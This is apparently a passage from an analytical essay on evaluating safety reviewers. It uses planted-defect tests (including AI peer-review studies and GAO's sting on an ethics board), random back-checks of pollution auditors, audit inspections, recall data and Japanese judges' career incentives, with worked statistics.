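Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, made that comparison with AI reviewers. Two older open-weight models read 165 conference submissions with the authors' names removed, with prestigious affiliations and with obscure ones. The affiliation made no difference to the scores or to the number of errors found. But the models gave almost the same scores to papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected as to those they had clearly accepted, and caught only 12.1 per cent of 145 planted errors. Impartial but poor reviewing is what one would expect from ineffective review rather than capture.

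Invented cases can test parts of a system that planted defects would not reach. GAO also made up an ethics board, listed a three-legged dog called Trooper as its president, and registered it online with the US Department of Health and Human Services. One real company sent the board a plan to review, and five others enquired. The department then approved a compliance agreement for the invented device company, which named the invented board as its reviewer. Officials replied that registration was never meant as an endorsement. But staff at one of the boards that turned down Adhesiabloc said the department's approval number had made the company look credible.

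The forensic laboratory in Houston uses invented cases for the same reason. According to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, its staff first studied how evidence normally arrives in each section so that the cases would test the laboratory's whole quality system as well as the analysts.

### Planted errors in scientific papers

Much of the recent work with planted defects comes from scientific peer review, which is a useful model for safety review because in both a reviewer reads a long document written by someone who wants it approved. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites controlled studies in which expert human reviewers missed major errors and still recommended acceptance. The largest new experiments test AI reviewers, which can read the same paper many times at little cost.

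Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, while the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found nothing extra, so the improvement came from combining different systems. A second reviewer is therefore more useful if it tends to miss different errors from the first.

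All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. This should worry reviewers of safety documents, since a submitter with something to hide is more likely to leave out a bad result than to include one that contradicts the conclusion. The boards that rejected Adhesiabloc succeeded largely because they noticed what was missing, a skill that a test made up only of false statements would not have measured.

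In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 astrophysics and machine learning papers, at three levels from subtle to blatant. Most systems caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. The weakest missed most of the blatant errors too, while the strongest caught between 57 and 73 per cent of the subtle ones. A single average would hide whether a reviewer overlooks only subtle errors or nearly all of them.

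The instructions also mattered. When Zubeldia and colleagues asked only for a referee's report, three leading models caught 60.5, 36.7 and 11.9 per cent of the errors in the astrophysics papers. Detailed instructions raised the weakest model's rate to 37.3 per cent. Another system could have downloaded the papers that each article cited but, according to its logs, never did. It caught 27 per cent of the false citations, whereas a system that had to read the cited papers caught 47 per cent. This advantage disappeared on the machine-learning papers, perhaps because the models had already been trained on that literature. Evaluators should therefore check what evidence a reviewer opened, even if it had access to all of it.

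Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores are not a reliable measure of what AI reviewers can do now. The lessons about test design don't depend on the scores.

### How much a few tests can show

Suppose an evaluator plants one defect in each of ten cases and the reviewer catches none. The method used earlier for an unbroken run of approvals puts the reviewer's catch rate for such defects below about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, so ten tests are enough to show a serious problem.

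Showing that a reviewer is good takes many more tests. By the same calculation, a reviewer that catches ten out of ten planted defects could still have a miss rate of up to 26 per cent. It would have to catch 59 in a row to bring that limit below 5 per cent, and 299 to bring it below 1 per cent.

Mixed results can also be informative. Suppose a reviewer catches 8 out of 10, and the evaluator wants to compare a catch rate of 90 per cent with one of 30 per cent. Each catch is three times as probable at the higher rate (0.9 / 0.3), and each miss is one-seventh as probable (0.1 / 0.7). The likelihood ratio is therefore:

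3⁸ / 7² = 6,561 / 49 ≈ 134

The result favours the good reviewer over the bad one by about 134 to 1. An evaluator who first thought the bad reviewer ten times as likely as the good one should now think the good one about 13 times as likely as the bad. No pass rate could have shifted the odds that much without outside information about the submissions.

But ten tests are too few to distinguish between closer catch rates. The same 8 out of 10 favours a catch rate of 90 per cent over one of 60 per cent by only 1.6 to 1, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 44 to 97 per cent.

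Coast failed a single test. A reviewer that misses 70 per cent of such cases is seven times as likely to fail one test as a reviewer that misses 10 per cent, so the vote alone was moderate evidence against Coast. The minutes, the email and the chair's admission made the case much stronger because they showed how the board had reached its decision. When an evaluator can run only a few tests, the reviewer's working papers may be more useful than the score.

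These calculations apply only to the kinds of defect in the test. If a board catches 90 per cent of faults in consent forms and 20 per cent of dangerous doses, an evaluator who plants equal numbers of each will find a catch rate of about 55 per cent. But if four-fifths of the unsound plans the board actually receives have dangerous doses and the rest have faulty consent forms, its true catch rate is 34 per cent. Litvak spread his errors evenly across categories and acknowledges that nobody knows how common each type is in real papers. Reporting a separate rate for each kind of defect partly avoids this problem, but each rate is then based on fewer tests.

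If the planted defects do resemble real ones, the results make the pass rate useful again. An evaluator who knows *m* and *f* can rearrange the earlier formula to find the sound share:

*q* = (pass rate − *m*) / (1 − *f* − *m*)

Two boards can each have a pass rate of 98 per cent and a false refusal rate of 1 per cent, yet one can approve unsound cases nearly ten times as often as the other. If tests put the first board's miss rate at 20 per cent, about 1.3 per cent of its cases are unsound, and it wrongly approves about one case in 400. If tests put the second board's miss rate at 70 per cent, about 3.4 per cent of its cases are unsound, and it wrongly approves about one in 41.

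### Why a test needs sound cases too

A reviewer that refused everything would catch every planted defect, so the evaluator also has to include *sound controls*, which are cases that meet the standard, and count how many the reviewer refuses.

Suppose two reviewers each receive ten defective cases and ten sound ones, and each refuses eight of the defective cases. The first also refuses eight of the sound cases, so its refusals don't help identify which cases are defective. The second refuses only one sound case. If it had chosen its nine refusals at random, the chance of eight or more being defective would be about 1 in 365.

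A high pass rate limits how often a reviewer can refuse sound cases. If most of a board's ordinary cases are sound and it refuses 2 per cent of all of them, its false refusal rate can't be much above 2 per cent. The sound cases added to the test as controls instead show whether the board is behaving normally during the test. If it refuses three of ten controls, it has probably noticed that someone is testing it, and its score on the planted defects will overstate how well it normally catches them.

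Litvak had no controls, so his figures show only what the systems caught. One system made 704 comments on the ten papers and caught 66 planted errors. Some of the other comments may have identified real faults in the original papers, and some may have been nonsense. In a safety review, a submitter would have to answer all of them.

Zubeldia and colleagues sent each system a version of every paper with no planted errors. On the 15 astrophysics papers, their own system raised 106 objections, of which only about 3 per cent were clearly false. That reflects well on the system, but it also means that many of these papers had real or at least arguable faults, so a case cannot be assumed sound just because nobody planted a defect in it. Their false-positive rate is the share of objections that were wrong, which differs from a false refusal rate, the share of sound papers that the system would have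 turned down.

The evaluator can partly avoid this difficulty by giving one group of reviewers the original case and another group the same case with the defect added, assigning the versions at random. Both versions share any faults in the original, so a systematic difference in refusals must come from the planted defect. It also helps to count a catch only if the reviewer names the defect. Alharbi required each review to identify where the error was and what was wrong with it, which prevents a reviewer from getting credit for refusing a case on unrelated grounds.

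### Objections

Dueber told the hearing that GAO had committed fraud against an innocent company and that Congress should have called a conference of industry leaders instead. Coast's press release, carried in Applied Clinical Trials as *Coast IRB Tells Congressional Committee Sting Operation Was Illegal and Harmful* (2009), added that the investigators had forged the researcher's medical licence after Coast asked for proof of one. Coast argued that it had no reason to suspect forgery because no real client had ever tried it.

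This is a reasonable defence of accepting the licence, which also fooled the two boards that handled the plan well. But the documents showed that safety evidence was missing, and a board would have needed to ask even an honest applicant for it. A conference would probably not have revealed that Coast's chair voted on plans she had not fully read.

A regular programme can avoid deceiving reviewers unfairly more easily than a one-off investigation can. Reviewers can agree, as a condition of their contract or accreditation, to receive a set number of test cases a year without knowing which cases are tests. The evaluator can also promise to publish results only after several tests, so that a single poor result does not put a company out of business.

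Cost is a more practical obstacle. Dueber said Coast had spent over $100,000 defending itself and would have to lay off at least five people, though most of that resulted from the publicity, not from reading a false application. In a routine programme, the main expense is reviewers' time. This hardly matters with AI reviewers, since Litvak paid about 30 cents a paper for the system that did best. A committee that decides five major cases a year cannot run 59 separate tests. The evaluator could plant several defects in each of a few cases, but finding one might make the reviewer search harder for the rest. Zubeldia and colleagues put four errors in each copy and found no sign that a severe error distracted the systems from the others, but they could not rule out that having several errors changed how the systems read.

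Planting defects in real submissions is also dangerous, because a false dose that the reviewer misses could reach a patient. Someone outside the review therefore has to keep a list of every planted defect and remove them all before any approval takes effect.

Another objection is that the test may isolate one safeguard from others that would normally back it up. Joanne Less of the FDA told the hearing that a real trial of such a risky device would also have needed her agency's approval, so Coast's mistake alone should not have put patients at risk. The committee's chairman, Bart Stupak, answered that an applicant with a false clearance number would not have asked the FDA. Both points are fair. GAO tested Coast's judgement, and it would have needed a different experiment to find out whether the whole system would have stopped the trial.

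Evaluators can also choose defects that are too easy. Litvak's first set was so obvious that the AI models found almost all of them, so he had to start again with subtler ones. If a board refuses ten absurd plans, that shows very little about whether it would catch a slightly excessive dose, which it is more likely to see. Defects copied from real failures, such as trials that regulators later halted, are harder to dismiss as artificial. The evaluator should still ask an independent expert to confirm that a competent reviewer could find each defect from the documents provided.

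Reviewers may recognise a test, and this is the hardest problem to eliminate. In most forensic proficiency tests, analysts know they are being tested, and the samples arrive with different packaging and paperwork from real evidence. *Blind testing in firearms* cites research suggesting that analysts behave differently in these conditions, which may inflate their accuracy. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* reports that Peter Stout, who directs the Houston laboratory, has described blind testing as one of the laboratory's operating challenges.

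Alharbi's experiment gives a rough idea of how large the effect can be, at least for AI. The models caught 12.1 per cent of the planted errors at first, and 22.2 per cent of the same errors in the same papers when given a one-sentence instruction to check for inconsistencies. An open test may therefore measure how well reviewers look for defects when prompted, while the public depends on how well they look during routine reviews.

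Evaluators can limit the effect of recognised tests by asking reviewers to record which cases they suspect are tests before they learn the result, then reporting the score with and without those cases. In Houston, leaving out the 51 tests that analysts recognised reduces the total from 901 to 850. Since neither total includes a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate rises only from about 0.33 to 0.35 per cent. A committee with only ten tests could lose half its evidence this way.

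Ethics boards still have no agreed test of this kind. GAO later found that federal agencies had not worked out how best to evaluate the boards' effectiveness, partly because no validated measures existed. Planted defects could provide such a measure, but they show only how a reviewer handles the defects the tester thought of. After the Adhesiabloc test, the FDA said it had no specific knowledge that any of the studies Coast had reviewed lacked adequate protection for participants, but finding out would have required someone to reopen those studies' files.

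## Re-checking approved cases and following what happens later

To find out how many real flaws a reviewer has let through, an evaluator has to go back to the cases the reviewer approved. The evaluator can either do a *back-check*, an independent repeat of the review on a sample of those cases, or wait to see which approvals end badly.

### How a back-check works

The evaluator draws approved cases at random, so that neither the reviewer nor the submitters can influence the choice. A second reviewer with no stake in the result then judges each case against the same standard, using only what the first reviewer could have known on the day of approval. As with the firearms checks, the second reviewer shouldn't know the first one's conclusion. Including some refused cases helps, because a reviewer who knows that every case was approved also knows what the first reviewer concluded.

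Suppose a board approves 980 of 1,000 plans and refuses 20, and second reviewers find 5 unsound plans in a random sample of 100 approvals. That suggests about 49 unsound plans among all the approvals. Even if all 20 refused plans were unsound, the board missed about 49 of 69 unsound plans, or 71 per cent, leaving aside any it repaired. Because the sample is small, this minimum could be anywhere from about 45 to 85 per cent. Even 45 per cent would be poor, yet the board could truthfully report that 95 per cent of the sampled approvals had passed an independent check.

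Back-checks also differ in what they repeat. Rereading the same file can catch bad judgement, but false information in it will probably mislead the second reader too. To catch false information, the evaluator has to measure again what the file describes.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that did this. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant of the kind studied chose and paid a private audit firm, whose staff visited three times a year to measure pollution.

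Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. Plants that disclosed a price had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit cost an estimated 40,000 at the textile plants that made up most of the sample. This happened even though audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its right to conduct audits.

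Working with the state regulator, Duflo and colleagues took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed 233 of them under a new arrangement for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, which was 45,000 rupees in the first year.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced and typically came ten days after the audit.
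4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

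The table combines the experiment's estimates for all pollutants. The last row gives the minimum miss rate from the earlier formula, counting a reading above the legal limit as an unsound case.

| | Ordinary system | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
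| Minimum miss rate | 65% | 14% |

The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. The auditors' pass rate fell by 18 percentage points, although the plants were, if anything, slightly cleaner. The 29 per cent figure is the difference between the two rows above it, so it would understate the problem if auditors had also reported some clean readings as dirty.

The false readings clustered just below the limit, a pattern called *bunching*. For particulates, the fine matter in boiler smoke, auditors in the ordinary system reported 73 per cent of plants as emitting between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. Back-checks put only 19 per cent of plants in that range and 59 per cent above the limit. Bunching can also occur in accurate readings, if plants clean up just enough to comply or the regulator sets a limit that most plants can narrowly meet, but then the back-checks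 would have shown it too.

The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors have no reason to make a clean client look dirtier. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors reported a narrow pass by default because that was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low reading.

If a review has a numerical limit, an evaluator can check its existing records for values bunched near that limit. If there is bunching, re-measuring a few cases should show whether the values really cluster there or the reviewer only reported that they do.

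### Why the same auditors behaved differently

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. Within the same firm, auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new arrangement, compared with 15 points across all firms. The within-firm result helps rule out the possibility that reports differed only because the new arrangement attracted more honest or capable firms.

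The within-firm comparison also helps distinguish captured from ineffective review. A firm that reports accurately at one plant and falsely at another already knows how to measure pollution, so more training would probably have changed little. Money mattered, because the ordinary fee often didn't cover the work, but a firm with extra income could have spent it on better audits everywhere. The within-firm evidence is weaker when Duflo and colleagues compare audits directly with back-checks. The gap between the two also narrowed, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance.

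The experiment can't show which part of the arrangement had the largest effect, because it included too few plants to test each part separately and the parts probably depend on one another. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. A reputation for leniency would still be valuable to auditors, even with some back-checks, if plants could choose whom to hire.

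Two findings from outside the randomised comparison suggest that the individual parts of the new arrangement had some effect. Reported pollution at plants under the arrangement had been falling, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when pay for accuracy began. In the ordinary system, firms also seemed to report more accurately after a recent back-check on one of their clients. But a regulator that copied only the back-checks couldn't count on an 80 per cent reduction.

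About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the new arrangement was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Part of the effect comes from a few extreme readings at ordinary plants, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations.

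According to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the research, the regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking of auditors in January 2015. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the benefits might shrink over time if the people doing the double-checking began to collude with the auditors.

### When inspectors find fewer faults

Financial auditing has a permanent inspection programme, and its latest results show how hard it can be to judge the inspectors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a US regulator, re-checks a selection of finished company audits every year. Here the audit firm is the reviewer, and its approval is a signed opinion on a company's accounts. Inspectors record a serious deficiency if the firm lacked enough evidence for that opinion when it signed.

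*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency at the six largest firms.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

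The combined rate for the first four firms, known as the Big Four, fell from 20 per cent in 2024 to 8 per cent in 2025. The PCAOB put the rate across all the firms it inspected at 46 per cent in 2023 and expected 39 per cent for 2024.

These figures can't be generalised to all of a firm's audits, because inspectors mostly choose the ones they consider risky. In the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), inspectors picked 48 of the 64 audits for risk, 12 at random and 4 to examine particular topics. All three deficient audits were among the 48. Finding no deficiency in 12 random audits is compatible with a deficiency rate of up to 22 per cent across the firm. Choosing risky cases is a good way to find faults, but an evaluator who also wants to know how common faults are needs a larger random sample and should report its results separately.

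The Big Four's improvement has two competing explanations. EY credits a billion-dollar investment in technology and talent, and the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the profession's view, describes the lower rates as a sign of meaningful progress. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) raises the possibility that the inspectors have become more lenient.

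The post puts the odds of such a large fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000, and calculates that the rate would have been 14 to 17 per cent if earlier trends had continued. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget. Firms can also challenge draft findings in private before publication. The four final reports were dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The post suggests that the board may have removed some findings, but acknowledges that this is speculation. A different mix of audits could also have contributed, and the PCAOB cautions against comparing years.

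An inspector's low fault count is therefore as hard to interpret as a reviewer's high pass rate. In 2025 the same regulator found serious deficiencies in a third of the audits it inspected at BDO and Grant Thornton, and faults in 66 per cent of the brokerage audits it inspected, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Its staff could clearly still find faults, but the sceptics suspect that it favours the largest firms in particular, and these figures can't rule that out.

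Comparing the draft findings with the published ones would be a more direct test. The PCAOB can't release the drafts, but the CLS Blue Sky Blog points out that the audit committees of the Big Four's clients can ask their auditors for copies. An evaluator with more authority could have a second team inspect some of the same audits without seeing the first team's findings.

### What a documentation error shows

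A deficiency in an audit doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts are wrong. Inspectors often can't tell whether they are, because they see the auditor's papers and the company's public statements but have no direct access to its books. None of Deloitte's three deficient audits led to corrected accounts or a withdrawn opinion. Inspectors found that the firm had signed without enough evidence, which is a fault in the review even if the accounts were accurate.

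The same distinction matters for the surveillance court. The FBI's Woods Procedures require agents to keep a file supporting every factual statement in an application to the court. *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Horowitz, 2020) gives the first results of the Justice Department inspector general's check of 29 approved applications. The FBI could not find the original files for four of them. The inspectors found apparent errors or poorly supported statements in all of the other 25, with an average of about 20 per application.

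The Department and the FBI then reviewed all 29 applications in more detail. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) reports the results.

| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Inadequate support in the file, but adequate support found elsewhere | 209 |
| Errors that the Department judged immaterial | 205 |
| Errors that the Department judged material | 4 |
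| Errors that, in the Department's view, undermined the court's decision | 0 |

A missing document shows that an agent didn't follow the procedure and that the supervisor who signed the form probably didn't check properly, but the statement it was meant to support may still be true. Many of the 205 immaterial errors were small, including 42 wrong dates and 38 typing errors. An error is material if it could have influenced the court. One application, for example, described a target's support for an organisation but omitted evidence that the target had made the remarks to provoke law enforcement. The rest of the application might still have justified surveillance.

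The Department made these judgements about its own applications, and the inspector general took no position on which errors were material. One error the Department classed as immaterial was a statement in an application that the target had returned from a country of counterintelligence concern, when the file showed a return from a country on a different continent. An independent expert might have classed that error differently.

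The errors are weak evidence of how well the judges read the applications, because the court relies on the government's assurance that the facts are right. They are better evidence of how carefully the government prepared the applications, which Clarke's defence of the court depends on. If the government screened its requests as carefully as that defence assumes, errors should not have turned up in 27 of 29 approved applications.

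But the check doesn't establish that any of the 29 requests was unsound, and it could not have shown that unsound requests were rare. Even if the sample had been random, finding all 29 sound would be consistent with up to about 10 per cent of all approvals being unsound. The inspectors instead chose the 29 by judgement from more than 700. Because they compared each statement with its supporting file, they would not have noticed relevant facts that an agent had left out. The Department began separate reviews for omissions in May 2020.

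The audit also shows why re-checks should come without warning. FBI and Justice Department lawyers had already been reviewing some approved applications, but they told field offices in advance which ones they would examine, so agents could gather missing documents beforehand. Horowitz counted about 390 issues in their reports on 42 applications, about 9 each, which was less than half the rate the inspector general's staff found. The two groups may have counted issues differently, but Horowitz had reasoned that advance notice would lead to fewer findings. The Department has since said it will stop giving notice.

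### Recalls, accidents and revoked approvals

If approved cases later cause harm, an evaluator can learn something that the files alone would not show. AI-enabled medical devices are a useful example because the FDA has authorised hundreds of them and records recalls. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices and found that 43 (4.8 per cent) had been recalled by August 2024. The recall rate was 2.6 per cent for devices with a reported clinical study and 7.8 per cent for those without one.

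*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 950 devices. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for manufacturer type, medical specialty and period of clearance. Ren and colleagues adjusted for more device features and found a much weaker association, with wide uncertainty. These results give the FDA a reason to reconsider how much clinical evidence it requires, but they don't show how many of its approvals were mistakes.

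One reason is delay, as half of the recalls that Ren and colleagues studied came more than 458 days after authorisation. Lee and colleagues estimate that 3.4 per cent of devices are recalled within one year and 8.2 per cent within five. An evaluator who checked after one year would therefore find only about two-fifths of the devices that will be recalled within five. A reviewer with many recent approvals will look better than it is, so evaluators should compare approvals of the same age.

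Many problems also go unreported. Ren and colleagues searched a US database of device problems and the safety notices of 18 European countries for the 43 recalled devices, and found nothing on 22 of them in either source. Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls, so a manufacturer might fix a dangerous fault without affecting the figures. Drug-safety specialists face the same difficulty, and *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* suggests repeating calculations with up to ten times the observed number of cases to see whether under-reporting could change the conclusion.

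The number of recalls and revoked approvals also depends on how hard somebody looks for problems. A reviewer that keeps testing what it has approved will find more reasons to revoke, while a careless one may never revoke anything. An evaluator should find out how many approvals the reviewer rechecked before treating a low number of revocations as good news.

Accidents can also follow sound approvals. Suppose 2 per cent of approvals are unsound, and that an accident follows 5 per cent of the unsound approvals and 1 per cent of the sound ones. An unsound approval is then five times as likely to be followed by an accident, yet about nine in ten accidents follow a sound one. Among the recalled devices, the most commonly reported problem was that people had not used the device as the manufacturer expected. A reviewer might have foreseen some of that misuse but hardly all of it.

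An accident is therefore a reason to reopen the file and ask whether the case met the standard when it was approved. Knowing about the accident makes its cause look obvious, so the evaluator should hide the outcome from the experts who re-check the file and mix it with files from cases without accidents. If the experts find that the accident cases fell short of the standard no more often than the others, the accidents are weak evidence against the reviewer.

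The outcomes of refused cases can't be observed directly, because nobody finds out what would have happened if they had been approved. An evaluator can count the people harmed by a bad drug that a regulator approved, but not the people a good drug would have saved if the regulator refused it. A reviewer judged only on accidents can therefore always improve its record by refusing more cases. Cases that one reviewer refused and another approved partly solve this problem, since their outcomes can be observed. However, they aren't typical refusals, because submitters are more likely to persist with cases they believe in.

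### How long a clean record has to be

When a record shows no accidents, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked for harm, how many patients were studied, and for how long. In the earlier example, about 0.03 per cent of Reviewer A's approvals and about 19 per cent of Reviewer B's were unsound, which shows how much the answers matter.

Suppose that one unsound approval in 100 leads to a disaster and that sound approvals never do. About one in 530 of B's approvals will lead to a disaster. After 100 approvals, B still has an 83 per cent chance of a clean record, so a clean record favours A by only about 1.2 to 1. The table shows how many approvals without a known disaster would favour A by 20 to 1.

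| What the evaluator can see | Approvals needed |
|---|---|
| Every disaster, immediately | About 1,600 |
| Half of all disasters, because the rest are never traced to the approval | About 3,200 |
| Half of all disasters, and only two-fifths have had time to happen | About 8,000 |

A committee that approves five products a year would need about 320 years to reach even the first figure of 1,600 approvals. If sound approvals also led to a disaster once in 1,000 cases, even reviewer A would have only about a 20 per cent chance of getting through 1,600 approvals without one. The evaluator would then have to compare the number of disasters with the number expected for each reviewer, about 1.6 for A and 4.3 for B.

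A clean record is much more informative when harm is common and appears quickly. If one in five unsound approvals caused visible harm and sound ones caused none, about 80 clean approvals would favour A by 20 to 1. Outcomes can therefore be good evidence of how a reviewer handles frequent, minor failures but almost no evidence of how it handles catastrophic ones.

Back-checks avoid most of this problem because an unsound case counts as a miss whether or not it ever hurts anyone. If the second reviewers made no mistakes and found 15 randomly chosen approvals all sound, that result would favour A by about 20 to 1, as much as 1,600 approvals without a disaster. If they noticed only half of the unsound cases, the evaluator would need about 31 approvals, all judged sound, to favour A as strongly.

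## Comparing reviewers and their incentives

The pollution auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly once the plants no longer chose and paid them. Few evaluators can run an experiment like that, but most can find out what a reviewer gains or loses by refusing approval. They can then check whether the reviewers with the most to lose also approve the most. This check is necessary because a reviewer with a motive to approve may still resist it.

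### Japan's conviction rate

A trial can be treated as a review in which the prosecutor submits a case and the court approves it by convicting or refuses it by acquitting. In 1994 Japanese district courts convicted 49,598 of 49,643 defendants, or 99.9 per cent. Most of the defendants had confessed, but the courts also convicted 98.8 per cent of the 3,648 who contested the charges. American federal courts convicted about 77 per cent of defendants at trial.

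In *Why Is the Japanese Conviction Rate So High?*, Ramseyer and Rasmusen (2000) considered two explanations. One is that prosecutors bring only very strong cases. Japan had about 700 arrests a year per prosecutor, excluding traffic offences, compared with 480 per state prosecutor in the United States. Japanese prosecutors charged only 17.5 per cent of people arrested for ordinary crimes, while American prosecutors charged roughly 42 per cent of those arrested for serious crimes. The other explanation is that judges are afraid to acquit.

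| Prosecutors' screening | Judges' review | Conviction rate | Innocent people convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Fair | High | Few |
| Careful | Convicts everyone | High | Few |
| Careless | Fair | Lower | Few |
| Careless | Convicts everyone | High | More |

They thought the second row unlikely to last, since prosecutors have little reason to be careful if judges convict everyone. But the same reasoning weakens the argument from short staffing. Busy prosecutors choose the cases that are easiest to win, and these are the cases against guilty people only if judges make innocent people harder to convict. The sociologist David Johnson also disputed that the prosecutors were overworked. He counted indictments per prosecutor, whereas Ramseyer and Rasmusen counted arrests. Whether or not prosecutors were overworked, the argument needs evidence about the judges.

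### What happened to judges who acquitted

Most Japanese judges spend their whole careers in a national service whose personnel office reassigns them roughly every three years. Almost all consider branch offices in smaller cities the worst postings. Ramseyer and Rasmusen took the 321 judges who had published an opinion in a criminal case in 1976 or 1979 and measured how much of the next ten years each spent in branch offices. They adjusted for seniority, exam record, published output, earlier postings and membership of a left-wing lawyers' group. The table gives their predictions for an otherwise typical judge.

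| Judge's record | Share of the next decade in branch offices |
|---|---|
| No reversed acquittal and no acquittal when sitting alone | 22% |
| Acquitted on a panel, and a higher court reversed it | 42% |
| Acquitted alone, and a higher court upheld it | 44% |
| Acquitted alone, and a higher court reversed it | 59% |

A mistaken acquittal could keep a judge in an unpopular posting for years, but judges whose convictions were reversed suffered almost no penalty. In the abstract of an early version of the paper, Ramseyer and Rasmusen (1998) concluded that judges faced "seriously biased incentives", which also gave prosecutors less reason to charge only the obviously guilty.

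In the published version, Ramseyer and Rasmusen (2001) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same 321 judges. The career penalties remained, but the judges who suffered them had acquitted because of how they interpreted a statute or the constitution, often in politically charged cases. Two had ruled that limits on election campaigning were unconstitutional. None had acquitted because prosecutors had charged the wrong person. Ramseyer and Rasmusen now argued that the personnel office penalised judges for their politics or for poor legal reasoning, and that the conviction rate was probably high because prosecutors chose their cases carefully.

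Acquitting defendants hurts Japanese judges' careers on average, but that average is misleading if only certain acquittals have this effect. Similarly, when refusing approval appears to hurt safety reviewers' careers, an evaluator should read the refusals before interpreting that pattern.

The later conclusion also goes beyond the data. The 2000 manuscript lists 18 judges who acquitted alone. Only two of them clearly did so on the facts, both in tax-fraud cases, and neither spent any of the next decade in a branch office. With only two judges, that result is compatible with a penalty in up to 78 per cent of such cases. None of the listed acquittals was for mistaken identity, so they can't show that a judge could safely decide that the police had arrested the wrong person.

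Some of the acquittals classed as legal were also close to factual judgments. One judge acquitted a construction supervisor of manslaughter because the prosecution had not shown negligence, and spent 87 per cent of the next decade in branch offices, compared with a predicted 40 per cent. Three judges excluded an unreliable confession, which is one of the main ways a court protects innocent people. Two of them spent more time in branch offices than predicted, although all three had also made a controversial constitutional ruling.

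The career data measure how much acquitting hurt judges' careers, but not whether fear of that harm changed any verdicts. One test would be to compare judges close to the retirement age of 65 with younger colleagues in similar cases. The older judges have few postings left to lose, so if fear produces convictions, they should acquit more often.

### Favouring large firms without capture

Critics of regulators often cite better treatment of large, established firms than of small or new ones as another sign of capture. The economist George Stigler advised scholars to infer a regulation's real purpose from who benefits. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) shows why that inference can be wrong.

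Carpenter modelled an agency deciding when to approve a drug. Patients want the drug, so the agency has a reason to approve it quickly, but approving a dangerous drug would permanently damage its reputation. The agency therefore keeps studying the drug until waiting for more information is no longer worthwhile. In the basic model, no firm has any political influence.

Large firms still do better, because they have submitted more products and the agency knows them better. In a simplified version of the model, the agency needs 5 units of information about a drug before approving it and gains 1 unit from each month of review. If it starts with 1 unit for a familiar firm and half a unit for a new one, the familiar firm's review takes 4 months and the new firm's takes 4.5, even if the drugs are equally safe. In the full model, a familiar firm with a somewhat poor safety record can sometimes win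 approval sooner than an unknown firm.

Being first to treat a disease also helps a drug get approved sooner, because patients with no alternative press hardest for approval. Later drugs can wait longer even if they are better. Large firms also benefit from this because they can more easily afford to enter a new market early.

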